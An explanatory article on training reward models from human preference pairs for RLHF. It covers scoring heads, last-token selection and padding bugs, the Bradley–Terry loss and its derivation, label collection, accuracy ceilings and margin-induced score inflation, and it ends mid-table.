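# Training a reward model on human preference pairs and turning its scores into probabilities

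## What a reward model is and how it is built from a language model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers build it from a language model, a neural network that predicts text, by changing the model to output a score instead of words. They train it on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for which one a person preferred. The reward model then supplies the reward for training a second language model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system receives a number for each output it produces and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned high numbers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and is now a standard stage in making chat assistants.

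### Why training needs a score

People could in principle give the rewards themselves, but reinforcement learning needs far more rewards than people can give, so the rest must come from another source. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues put GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, through 2 million rounds of producing a response and receiving a reward. They had about 60,000 human judgments for their summarization tasks.

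People also find it hard to give absolute scores. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked for them and found that people could not draw fine distinctions consistently, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful for learning. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected labels from both people and language models. They chose comparisons because they saw no practical way to hold such a mixed group to one scoring standard.

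The algorithm needs numerical rewards, but the developer has only rankings of pairs. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the task as training a function whose scores are consistent with those rankings. The rankings are also noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. No scoring function can match every label in such data, so a reward model learns how probable each preference is.

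Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on responses that people had written as demonstrations. They then sampled several responses to each prompt from their models, had labelers rank them, and trained a reward model to predict which of two responses the labelers would prefer. Finally, they used the fine-tuned model as the policy. It answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the policy to raise the scores. Developers can repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's responses.

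*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots before it was used on language. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A network learned to assign a reward to each moment so that the better clip had the higher total. The system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text by asking people to choose the best of four continuations or summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of its policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43%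 for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to many kinds of instructions, with reward-model training data covering 33,000 prompts. Their labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters.

In all three of the language projects the policy's reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

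R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's raw score, the unbounded number it outputs before any conversion. π(y|x) is the probability the policy now gives the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows as the policy gives more probability to text that the starting model would rarely have produced. It is included largely because the reward model learned from a limited range of text, and its scores are less reliable outside that range.

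Some tasks don't need a reward model because a rule can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. Liu and colleagues note the growing interest in such rewards. They also note that no simple rule captures most of what people like or dislike in a response, so reward models are still useful.

### Log-odds, logits and the functions that connect them to probabilities

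Five terms recur in everything written about reward models. They are easiest to learn on small numbers.

*Log-odds* are another way to write a probability. If a person prefers response A to response B with probability 0.8, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.2 has log-odds of about −1.39. Unlike a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, log-odds can be any real number, which suits a network whose last layer can output any number.

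The *sigmoid* function, 1/(1 + e^−z), goes the other way and turns log-odds z into a probability. The sigmoid of 1.39 is 0.8.

A *logit* is the unbounded number that a classifier outputs for a class before it is converted to a probability. In statistics, the word means log-odds. A machine-learning logit equals the log-odds only when the classifier has a single output that goes into a sigmoid. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues built such a classifier to judge whether an Amazon review was positive, and used its logit directly as a reward. A logit of 2 from that classifier corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the review is positive.

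*Softmax* converts several logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A logit of 2 no longer corresponds to a fixed probability, because the probability also depends on the other logits.

*Cross-entropy* is the usual penalty for training a classifier. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so the penalty is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 1.61 when it is 0.2.

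For a preference pair, the log-odds that a person prefers the first response equal the score gap, which is the first response's raw score minus the second's. If the raw scores are 3.1 and 1.7, the gap is 1.4, and the sigmoid converts it to a probability of 0.80. The comparison loss used in training is the cross-entropy between this probability and the person's actual choice.

### Replacing the text output with a score

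A reward model is built from a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. The transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, the top layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes what the network has computed from the text up to that point. A final linear layer, called the language-modeling head or unembedding layer, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

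To build a reward model, a developer deletes that final layer and puts a much smaller one in its place. Ouyang and colleagues describe theirs as the fine-tuned model "with the final unembedding layer removed". The new layer, often called the reward head or scoring head, computes

r = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state at one chosen token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single constant that some builders leave out. The constant adds the same amount to every response's score, so it cancels in any score gap.

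The scoring head is much smaller than the text head it replaces. The *Llama 2* documentation page for Hugging Face's Transformers library gives default settings close to those of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, with hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The text head of such a model has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, while the scoring head has 4,096. In Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 model, the text head has about 64 million weights and the scoring head has 1,280.

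The new weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. But the head can use the network underneath, which has already learned to represent grammar, facts, tone and much else. Training usually adjusts both the network and the head, but it can adjust the head alone. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes an openly available reward model, GRM-llama3-8B-distill, whose builders trained only the linear head on top of an unchanged Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and calls the result competitive. This case suggests that the hidden states contain much of the information that separates better responses from worse ones before any reward training begins.

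Code for reward models handles many texts at once, in a batch. Take 16 texts of up to 512 tokens each and the Llama sizes above. The data change shape at each step:

| Step | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 16 × 512 | one token number per position |
| Top layer of the transformer | 16 × 512 × 4,096 | one hidden state per position |
| Selection of one position per text | 16 × 4,096 | one hidden state per text |
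| Scoring head | 16 × 1 | one raw score per text |

The original text head would have output 16 × 512 × 32,000 numbers from the same batch.

Each text consists of the prompt followed by one response, so a preference pair takes up two of the 16 rows. The network scores each text separately, and subtracting one score from the other then compares the two responses. Because the model can score a single response, it can be used in reinforcement learning, where the policy may have produced only one response to the prompt.

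Builders have started from different kinds of language model. Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained model, Stiennon and colleagues used one they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues used their model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Recent builders mostly use a ready-made instruction-tuned model. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved computation and training the largest reward models could be unstable. The choice of starting model affects more than accuracy. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that a reward model carries over leanings from the model it is built on. Few independent starting points are in use. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 top models on RewardBench, the best-known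 test of reward models, shared a base model directly or indirectly or had been trained on very similar data.

Hugging Face's ready-made classification model produces a single score if the user sets the number of labels to one, but its built-in loss for that setting is mean squared error, which suits numerical ratings. A developer with preference pairs has to compute the comparison loss separately.

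### Reading the score at the last real token

The scoring head takes one hidden state per text, but the language model produces one for every token. In a model that writes from left to right, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last hidden state reflects the complete response. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual choice is the hidden state at the end-of-sequence token, a special marker that closes the text.

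Finding that position in a batch takes some care because texts differ in length, and software fills the shorter rows with padding tokens, which carry no content, to make a rectangular block of numbers. Hugging Face's Llama classifier uses the last token in each row that is not padding. This requires a defined padding token, which Llama's original vocabulary lacks. According to the documentation, if the user has not defined one, the classifier uses the last position in each row. With padding on the right, that position holds padding for every text except the longest.

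In that case, the head still returns a number, but it computes the number from the hidden state at a filler token. Training on correctly placed scores never made that state a measure of quality. The amount of filler depends on the longest text in the batch, so the same response can receive different scores in different batches.

Padding on the left causes a different error. Lambert's sample code finds the last real token by counting the real tokens in a row and subtracting one. The code in *Reward Modeling*, a tutorial that turns the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama into a reward model with a 2,048-to-1 layer, does the same. If a row has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and six real tokens, this method always picks position 5. With padding on the right, the real tokens occupy positions 0 to 5, so position 5 is correct. With padding on the left, they occupy positions 4 to 9, so position 5 holds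 the second token of the text, and the score doesn't reflect the last four. In general, the score is read too early by the number of padding tokens. When a short response is batched with much longer texts, the score can be read from inside the prompt or from the padding.

The Transformers library has had this fault. Rocketknight1 (2025), a contributor, replaced the counting rule across the library's classification models but missed one. Sun, in *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`*, later found that the classifier built on BioGPT still used the old rule and, with left padding, "returned silently wrong logits and loss". The fault can go unnoticed for a long time because the output has the right shape and a plausible size, the program reports no error, and training on the misread positions may even make some progress.

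Some developers reuse the end-of-sequence token as padding, a practice that *When training Llama for sequence classification*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, describes as common. A search for the last non-padding token then also skips the real end-of-sequence token and stops at the final word or punctuation mark. This does no harm as long as training and later use follow the same convention. If they differ, the head receives a kind of hidden state that it wasn't trained on.

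### One score, one logit per class, or a word

The most common design is a scoring head with one output, which Lambert treats as the default. The training labels alone determine what that output means. When the head is trained on preference pairs, only the difference between two scores enters the loss, so a score of zero has no special meaning. The same head can also learn from labels on single responses, as in the outcome reward models Lambert describes, which learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect. The sigmoid of the single logit is then the estimated probability that the answer is correct.

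The head can also have one output per class. With three classes and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it has 3 × 4,096 weights and returns three logits. Lambert's example is a process reward model, which evaluates a chain of reasoning step by step. At the end of each step, the head outputs logits for correct, neutral and incorrect, and softmax turns them into probabilities. A classifier that separates toxic from non-toxic responses can use the same design with two classes.

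A head with two logits looks richer than a head with one, but for the probabilities it is not. Call the logits a and b. Softmax gives the first class the probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where the right-hand side follows from dividing top and bottom by e^a. It is the sigmoid of a − b. Logits of 2.5 and 0.5 give 0.88, and so do logits of 7.5 and 5.5. The difference is itself the output of a one-number head. If a = w₁ · h + b₁ and b = w₂ · h + b₂, then

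a − b = (w₁ − w₂) · h + (b₁ − b₂),

which is one list of weights and one constant. A developer could subtract the two rows of a finished two-logit head, keep only the result, and obtain the same probability for every text. With three classes this no longer works, because two independent differences remain and no single number can hold both.

Lambert uses the same algebra to show that a softmax over the raw scores of two responses equals the sigmoid of the difference between those scores. Here, one head scores two texts, and the result is the probability that a person would choose one over the other. A two-class classifier instead produces two outputs for a single text, which give the probability that it belongs to each class.

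A developer can also keep the text head and build no new layer. The developer adds a question to the end of the text, such as whether the response is helpful, and looks at the probability that the model gives to "yes" as the next token. Lambert mentions a version of this from 2022, in which the labels "correct" and "incorrect" were tokens in the model's own vocabulary. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 3, the logit for "no" is 1, and all other tokens together contribute 10 to the softmax total. The probability of "yes" is then 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7 + 10), or 0.61. Most users would want to discard the other tokens and compare only the two answers, which gives 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. That is the sigmoid of 3 − 1, so the two-logit argument also applies here. The row of weights for "yes" minus the row for "no" amounts to a scoring head already contained in the text head. Before any further training, its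 weights come from ordinary text prediction, and the result depends on how the developer words the question.

Cobbe and colleagues built maths verifiers in 2021 that fall between the designs. According to Lambert, they kept the text head, continued training it to predict text, and computed the score from its logits using only two extra parameters, a multiplier and a constant.

A language model that keeps its text output can also serve as a reward model by writing out its judgment. Developers call this a generative reward model or a language model as judge. The model usually receives a prompt and two responses, writes a short comparison, and ends by choosing one response or declaring a tie. This verdict is a word, so getting a probability requires either reading the logits behind it or repeating the judgment many times and counting the verdicts.

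The table lists recent models alongside two from 2024 that researchers still study. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests five models, including both from 2024.

| Reward model | Year | Parameters | Starting model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen versions | 2025 | 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion | Qwen3 | one raw score |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama versions | 2025 | 1, 3 and 8 billion | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 Instruct | one raw score |
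| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 2024 | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 Instruct | one raw score |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3 | 19 values |
| RM-R1 | 2025 | 32 billion | Qwen Instruct, or Qwen distilled from DeepSeek | written judgment |
| J1 | 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | Llama | written judgment |

ArmoRM comes closest of this group to having one output per class, but its 19 outputs are ratings of separate qualities and do not have to sum to one as class probabilities do. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so a model with many outputs has to combine them. *AdaJudge* describes URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which learns to combine several quality attributes into a final reward.

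Whether a written judgment beats a plain score depends on the test. In July 2025 Liu and colleagues compared their Skywork models with generative ones. On RewardBench, their 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 96.4, against 93.3 for the 70-billion-parameter J1, 92.9 for the better RM-R1 model and 90.4 for the stronger setup of the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM. Skywork's own developers reported these results, but Lambert also reports that generative reward models tend to trail on such evaluations. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the same Skywork model scored 80.0, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a general reasoning model acting as judge, scored 86.2 at its highest effort setting.

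A scoring head takes less compute than a judge because it needs only one pass through the network per response, while a judge has to generate its text token by token. Repeating the judgment takes even more compute. With a majority vote over 32 judgments, the 8-billion-parameter J1 improved from 59.2 to 61.9 on a test of objectively correct answers. The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters and a single pass per response, scored 68.3 on the same test.

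## The comparison loss and how training with it runs

A preference pair records which of two responses a person chose, but it has no target scores. To train a reward model on that choice, a developer needs a formula for how likely a person is to pick each response, given the model's scores for both. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking a response is the sigmoid of its score minus the other response's score.

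### From noisy judgments to the sigmoid

The Bradley–Terry model comes from the statistics of ranking. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. In its original form, every item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. A player of strength 4 beats a player of strength 1 in four games out of five. A network's output can be negative, so reward models treat the raw score r as the logarithm of the strength. The probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

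P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ stands for the sigmoid.

We can derive this formula by assuming that people judge with error. Each response has a fixed utility r. A person comparing two responses perceives each one's utility as r plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher perceived utility. We also assume that the errors are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail, for which the probability of an error below t is exp(−e^−t).

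The perceived value of response 2 then falls below any number x with probability exp(−e^(r₂ − x)). The perceived value of response 1 has density e^(r₁ − x) · exp(−e^(r₁ − x)) at x. Response 1 wins when response 2 falls below it, so its chance of winning is the product of these two expressions, added up over all x:

P = ∫ e^(r₁ − x) · exp(−(e^r₁ + e^r₂) · e^−x) dx

Substituting s = e^−x turns this into e^r₁ times the integral of exp(−(e^r₁ + e^r₂) · s) over all positive s. That integral equals 1/(e^r₁ + e^r₂), so the result is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), the Bradley–Terry probability.

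Hamilton and colleagues credit this route to Thompson and Singh, who in 1967 also gave a reason to expect Gumbel errors. If a sensation reflects the strongest of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches the Gumbel curve when the stimuli follow a normal, logistic or exponential distribution, among others. If it reflects their average instead, its distribution approaches the normal curve.

Gaussian errors lead to Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid. The two models give similar probabilities in the middle of the range. When their errors have the same spread, a score gap of 2 means a preference probability of 0.881 under Bradley–Terry and 0.865 under Thurstone. They differ more at the extremes. At a gap of 5, the lower-scored response wins about one time in 150 under Bradley–Terry and about one time in 340 under Thurstone. Hamilton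 and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the preference for Bradley–Terry to its better fit with data and simpler mathematics.

The "error" in people's labels could come from differences between annotators. In this account, each response has one true utility, and each annotator has a personal bias for or against it. A given annotator's choice is fixed, so the only randomness is in which annotator the developer draws from the crowd. A probability of 0.8 then means that 80% of annotators would pick response 1. The same formula also fits a single wavering person who would pick response 1 on 80% of occasions, and one label per pair is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

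A shorter derivation assumes directly that the difference between the two errors follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry this way, as a special case of a framework in which a response's reward is a distribution instead of a single number. With three responses, the difference between the first and third errors must equal the sum of the other two differences, but Sun and colleagues point out that a sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic. Giving each response its own Gumbel error resolves this conflict, because differences that share an error are not independent.

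The derivation also gives raw scores a unit. If the errors were twice as wide, utilities would have to be twice as far apart to produce the same choice probabilities. The labels depend only on the ratio of the utility gap to the width of the errors, so training scales the scores relative to that width. Each extra point of score gap multiplies the predicted odds by e, about 2.72.

### The loss and its gradient

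Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the pairs are independent, the probability of all the labels together is the product of σ(gap) over the pairs, with each gap taken as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the goal into a quantity to minimize. Each pair then contributes the comparison loss:

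loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Some papers write it as log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is the same number.

Lambert warns that maximizing the average log-probability differs from maximizing the average probability. Suppose eight in ten people prefer response 1, and let g be its score minus the score of response 2. The average comparison loss is −0.8 · log σ(g) − 0.2 · log σ(−g). Its slope is σ(g) − 0.8, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.8, at a gap of 1.39. Maximizing the average probability, 0.8 · σ(g) + 0.2 · σ(−g), would instead widen the gap without limit. The logarithm therefore makes the trained score gap an estimate of the log-odds.

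For a single labeled pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)). Its size is the model's predicted probability that the rejected response would be preferred.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability given to the person's choice | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | −0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 |

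The gradient with respect to the score gap is always negative, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693, a useful baseline for reading a training log. The gradient's magnitude is more than seven times as large for a pair that the model ranks incorrectly by two points as for one it ranks correctly by two points. This magnitude never exceeds 1, so a single mislabeled pair cannot dominate a batch, however far the model's scores contradict its label.

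The loss gradients for the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so each update pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. These gradients cancel for the scoring head's constant b, so training never changes it.

### A binary classifier that reads one response at a time

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each feature of a case by a weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid. If a developer trains only the scoring head, the description is exact, because the gap is

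r_chosen − r_rejected = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected),

and the features are the differences between the two hidden states. If the developer trains the whole network, the features change during training, but the loss is still that of a binary classifier whose two classes are "response 1 preferred" and "response 2 preferred".

The network scores each response separately, so swapping the two only changes the sign of the difference between their scores. Their probabilities of being preferred therefore always sum to one, and neither depends on which response comes first.

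Training code relies on this symmetry. Lambert's version scores the chosen and rejected responses and averages −log σ of the differences. The chosen response always comes first in the subtraction, so the correct answer is "first" for every pair. An ordinary classifier with a free constant could drive its loss almost to zero by answering "first" every time. Subtracting the scores cancels the constant, so the reward model can't use this shortcut. Sun and colleagues also study a looser design that drops the subtraction and classifies each response separately as a winner or loser.

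### Scoring responses that people compared once or never

The classical Bradley–Terry model estimates a separate strength for every item, so it needs many comparisons per item. It suits Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite a count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there, an average of over 26,000 per model. In theory, estimating the strengths of N items reliably from random pairings requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Preference data for reward models often contain only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in a single pair.

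If each response had its own strength, such data would be useless. Raising the winner's strength always makes its one win more probable, so every winner's estimate would grow without limit and every loser's would shrink toward zero. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition for finite estimates: however the items are divided into two groups, at least one member of each group must have beaten a member of the other. An item with one win and no losses breaks that condition.

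A reward model avoids the problem by computing every score from the response's text with the same weights, rather than fitting a separate strength for each response. Training on a comparison between two explanations of a tax rule adjusts those weights, which also changes the scores of other explanations with similar hidden states. A response that nobody has compared still has a hidden state, and therefore a score. Sun and colleagues liken this to sports analysts rating a new team from its line-up and funding before it has played. Springall had already made each item's strength a weighted sum of known features in 1973, and a reward model instead uses features that a language model computes from the text.

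Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a neural network that scores fixed numerical summaries of the text. If the true utilities vary smoothly enough, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, and the score gaps approach the true utility gaps. The guarantee for gaps is weaker when one response is far better than the other, because probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly equal but correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9. Comparisons between responses of similar quality therefore give a more precise estimate of the gap.

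The theory assumes that new responses resemble those in the training data, but training the policy makes them less similar. *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* (Touvron et al., 2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy starts to produce a new range of responses. Meta therefore collected fresh comparisons from the latest chat model before each new round of training.

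### Collecting labels, including ties and weak preferences

Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers four to nine responses to a prompt and had them rank the whole set, because one ranking yields many comparisons (36 pairs from nine responses). Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to write a prompt and choose between two responses. To vary the responses, the team sampled them from two versions of the model and changed the randomness setting. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way, in weekly batches.

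The choice of pairs limits what the reward model can learn. Zhao notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn to recognize format or refusals but not subtle errors of fact. If the responses are too similar, labels become noisy and expensive. Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, but Sun and colleagues suggest also comparing responses to different prompts. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, the utilities of responses to different prompts differ more on average, so annotators would label such pairs correctly more often. Annotators would then have to judge, for example, whether a recipe is better as a recipe than a poem is as a poem.

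Developers must decide how to handle ties because the Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's limitations. The model can represent two responses as equally good by giving them equal scores, and so each a probability of 0.5, but it has no probability for the answer "neither". Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between responses of similar quality on their labeling screen, then dropped the tied pairs from training. This discards the information that the two scores should be close. A developer could keep it by counting a tie as half a win for each response, since the loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal.

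Touvron and colleagues instead required annotators to choose one response and rate their preference for it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". When two responses are nearly equal, the forced choice is close to random. Over many such pairs, the random choices roughly cancel out and the loss favors small gaps between the two scores, so these labels aren't harmful, but each one adds little information. The share of pairs in the weakest category grew over the project, as the chat models improved and their responses became harder to tell apart.

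### Batches and epochs

A response ranked among nine appears in eight comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all comparisons into one data set, the reward model was trained on each response up to eight times in a single pass and overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. They solved this by putting all comparisons for a prompt into the same training step. The network scores each of the nine responses once, and the code computes all 36 gaps between the scores, whereas handling the pairs separately would take 72 scorings. The code then divides the summed loss by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses does not count six times as much as a prompt with four.

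In one such step, three responses all start with a score of zero, and the labeler has ranked them A, B, C from best to worst. Each comparison pulls the winner's score up and the loser's down with a force of 0.5. A wins twice, for a total upward pull of 1, and C loses twice, for a total downward pull of 1. B wins once and loses once, so its pulls cancel and its score stays between the other two.

The sum over pairs treats the three comparisons as separate evidence, although they come from one ranking. Lambert describes an alternative, the Plackett–Luce model, which gives a probability to the whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the labeler picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. A softmax over the raw scores of the remaining responses gives the probability of each choice. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability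 of the ranking A, B, C is 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.49. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Starling, an early open chat model, used a reward model trained with the Plackett–Luce loss.

Most developers train for a single epoch, or one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one epoch quickly raised the loss on held-out data. Touvron and colleagues also saw overfitting when they trained for longer. One reason is that most pairs have only one label. If eight in ten people would prefer response 1, the average loss on fresh labels for that pair cannot fall below 0.50, but the loss on its one training label can fall toward zero. Repeated training on the pair can therefore keep widening the gap between the two scores until the model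 gives one response a probability near 1, even though people are divided.

Later papers used the settings in *Llama 2* as a template. For example, *UltraFeedback* (2023) used nearly the same settings to train a reward model on a large collection of AI-written ratings.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Touvron and colleagues | *UltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reward model used | 6 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
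| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Batch | 64 prompts, up to 2,304 pairs | 512 pairs | 512 pairs |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000009 | 0.000005 (0.00001 for smaller models) | 0.00001 |

### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

The usual check on a finished reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response has the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the excluded labelers with 69.6%, so most of their advantage over guessing carried over to new labelers.

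Labelers agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons, so a model accuracy of 72% isn't necessarily poor. The best possible predictor always names the response that most labelers prefer, and its accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair were equally contentious, each labeler would side with the majority 83.6% of the time, since 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726, and the highest possible accuracy would be 83.6%. If labelers were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would be 72.6%. Real data lie somewhere between, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether a model at 72.4% has room to improve.

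The ceiling also depends on how different the responses are. Sun and colleagues calculate it for a simple case in which the utilities of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. When annotators are moderately sharp and the responses moderately varied, only 67.5% of labels match the true order, and a perfect reward model would agree with only that share. Raising the variance of the utilities tenfold raises the ceiling to 84.3%. Sharper annotators also raise it, because it depends only on the product of annotator sharpness and the spread of the utilities.

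Touvron and colleagues found this pattern in real labels. They trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and measured each model's accuracy at each strength of preference.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
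| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

An overall accuracy of 63% thus combines good accuracy on clear cases with near-chance accuracy on pairs that the annotators found hard to separate. The figure also depends as much on the test as on the model. The same helpfulness model reached 72.0% on Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons and 80.0% on Stanford's collection of preferences from online forums.

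Recent models score much higher on standard benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' Skywork model, for example, reached 96.4% on RewardBench in 2025. Such scores are consistent with the limit that labeler disagreement puts on accuracy, because the tests draw largely on questions with known answers, which removes most of the disagreement. On a data set of ordinary tastes, a reported accuracy of 96% would more likely mean that test pairs had leaked into the training data or had been chosen because they were easy.

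Accuracy depends only on the sign of each score gap, so doubling every raw score would leave accuracy unchanged but turn a predicted probability of 0.88 into 0.98. The held-out comparison loss also depends on the size of the gaps, so developers who care about the probabilities need to track it as well. This difference matters when they add terms to the loss.

### Margins and the inflation of score gaps

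The plain comparison loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. Touvron and colleagues had a strength rating for every pair and used it by subtracting a margin m inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin is large when annotators rated one response "significantly better" and small when they rated the two as nearly equal. Lambert gives the example of two responses rated 5 and 2, which could have a margin of 3. With that margin, a score gap of 2 gives the same loss as a gap of −1 without a margin. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap rises from 0.119 to 0.731, so training separates the two responses more strongly even though the model already ranks them correctly. Touvron and colleagues found that the margin made their helpfulness model more accurate, mainly on pairs whose responses differed clearly.

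With a margin in the loss, the score gap no longer estimates the log-odds. In the earlier example, eight in ten people prefer response 1. Without a margin, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, and the sigmoid returns the correct 0.80. If every label carries the same margin, whichever response it favors, a margin of 1 moves the minimum to a gap of 2.15, where the sigmoid returns 0.90, and a margin of 3 moves it to 4.10, where the sigmoid returns 0.98. Subtracting the margin from the gap does not correct the estimate, since σ(2.15 − 1) is 0.76. A new pair also has no rating from which to set a margin.

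Touvron and colleagues saw the inflation in their own models. With the margin, the scores moved toward the extremes and split into two clusters, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. They were concerned about the effect on PPO, the algorithm that trains the policy, because it can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution. They recommended further work on calibrating the scores.

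Whether the inflation matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, since any transformation that preserves the order keeps the same best response. This holds when a developer samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, as Touvron and colleagues also did, but not for PPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In that case, doubling all score gaps has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as halving the penalty's weight β.

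Later work looked for margins that do not require a strength rating from annotators, or that suit mixed data:

| Work | Source of the margin |
|---|---|
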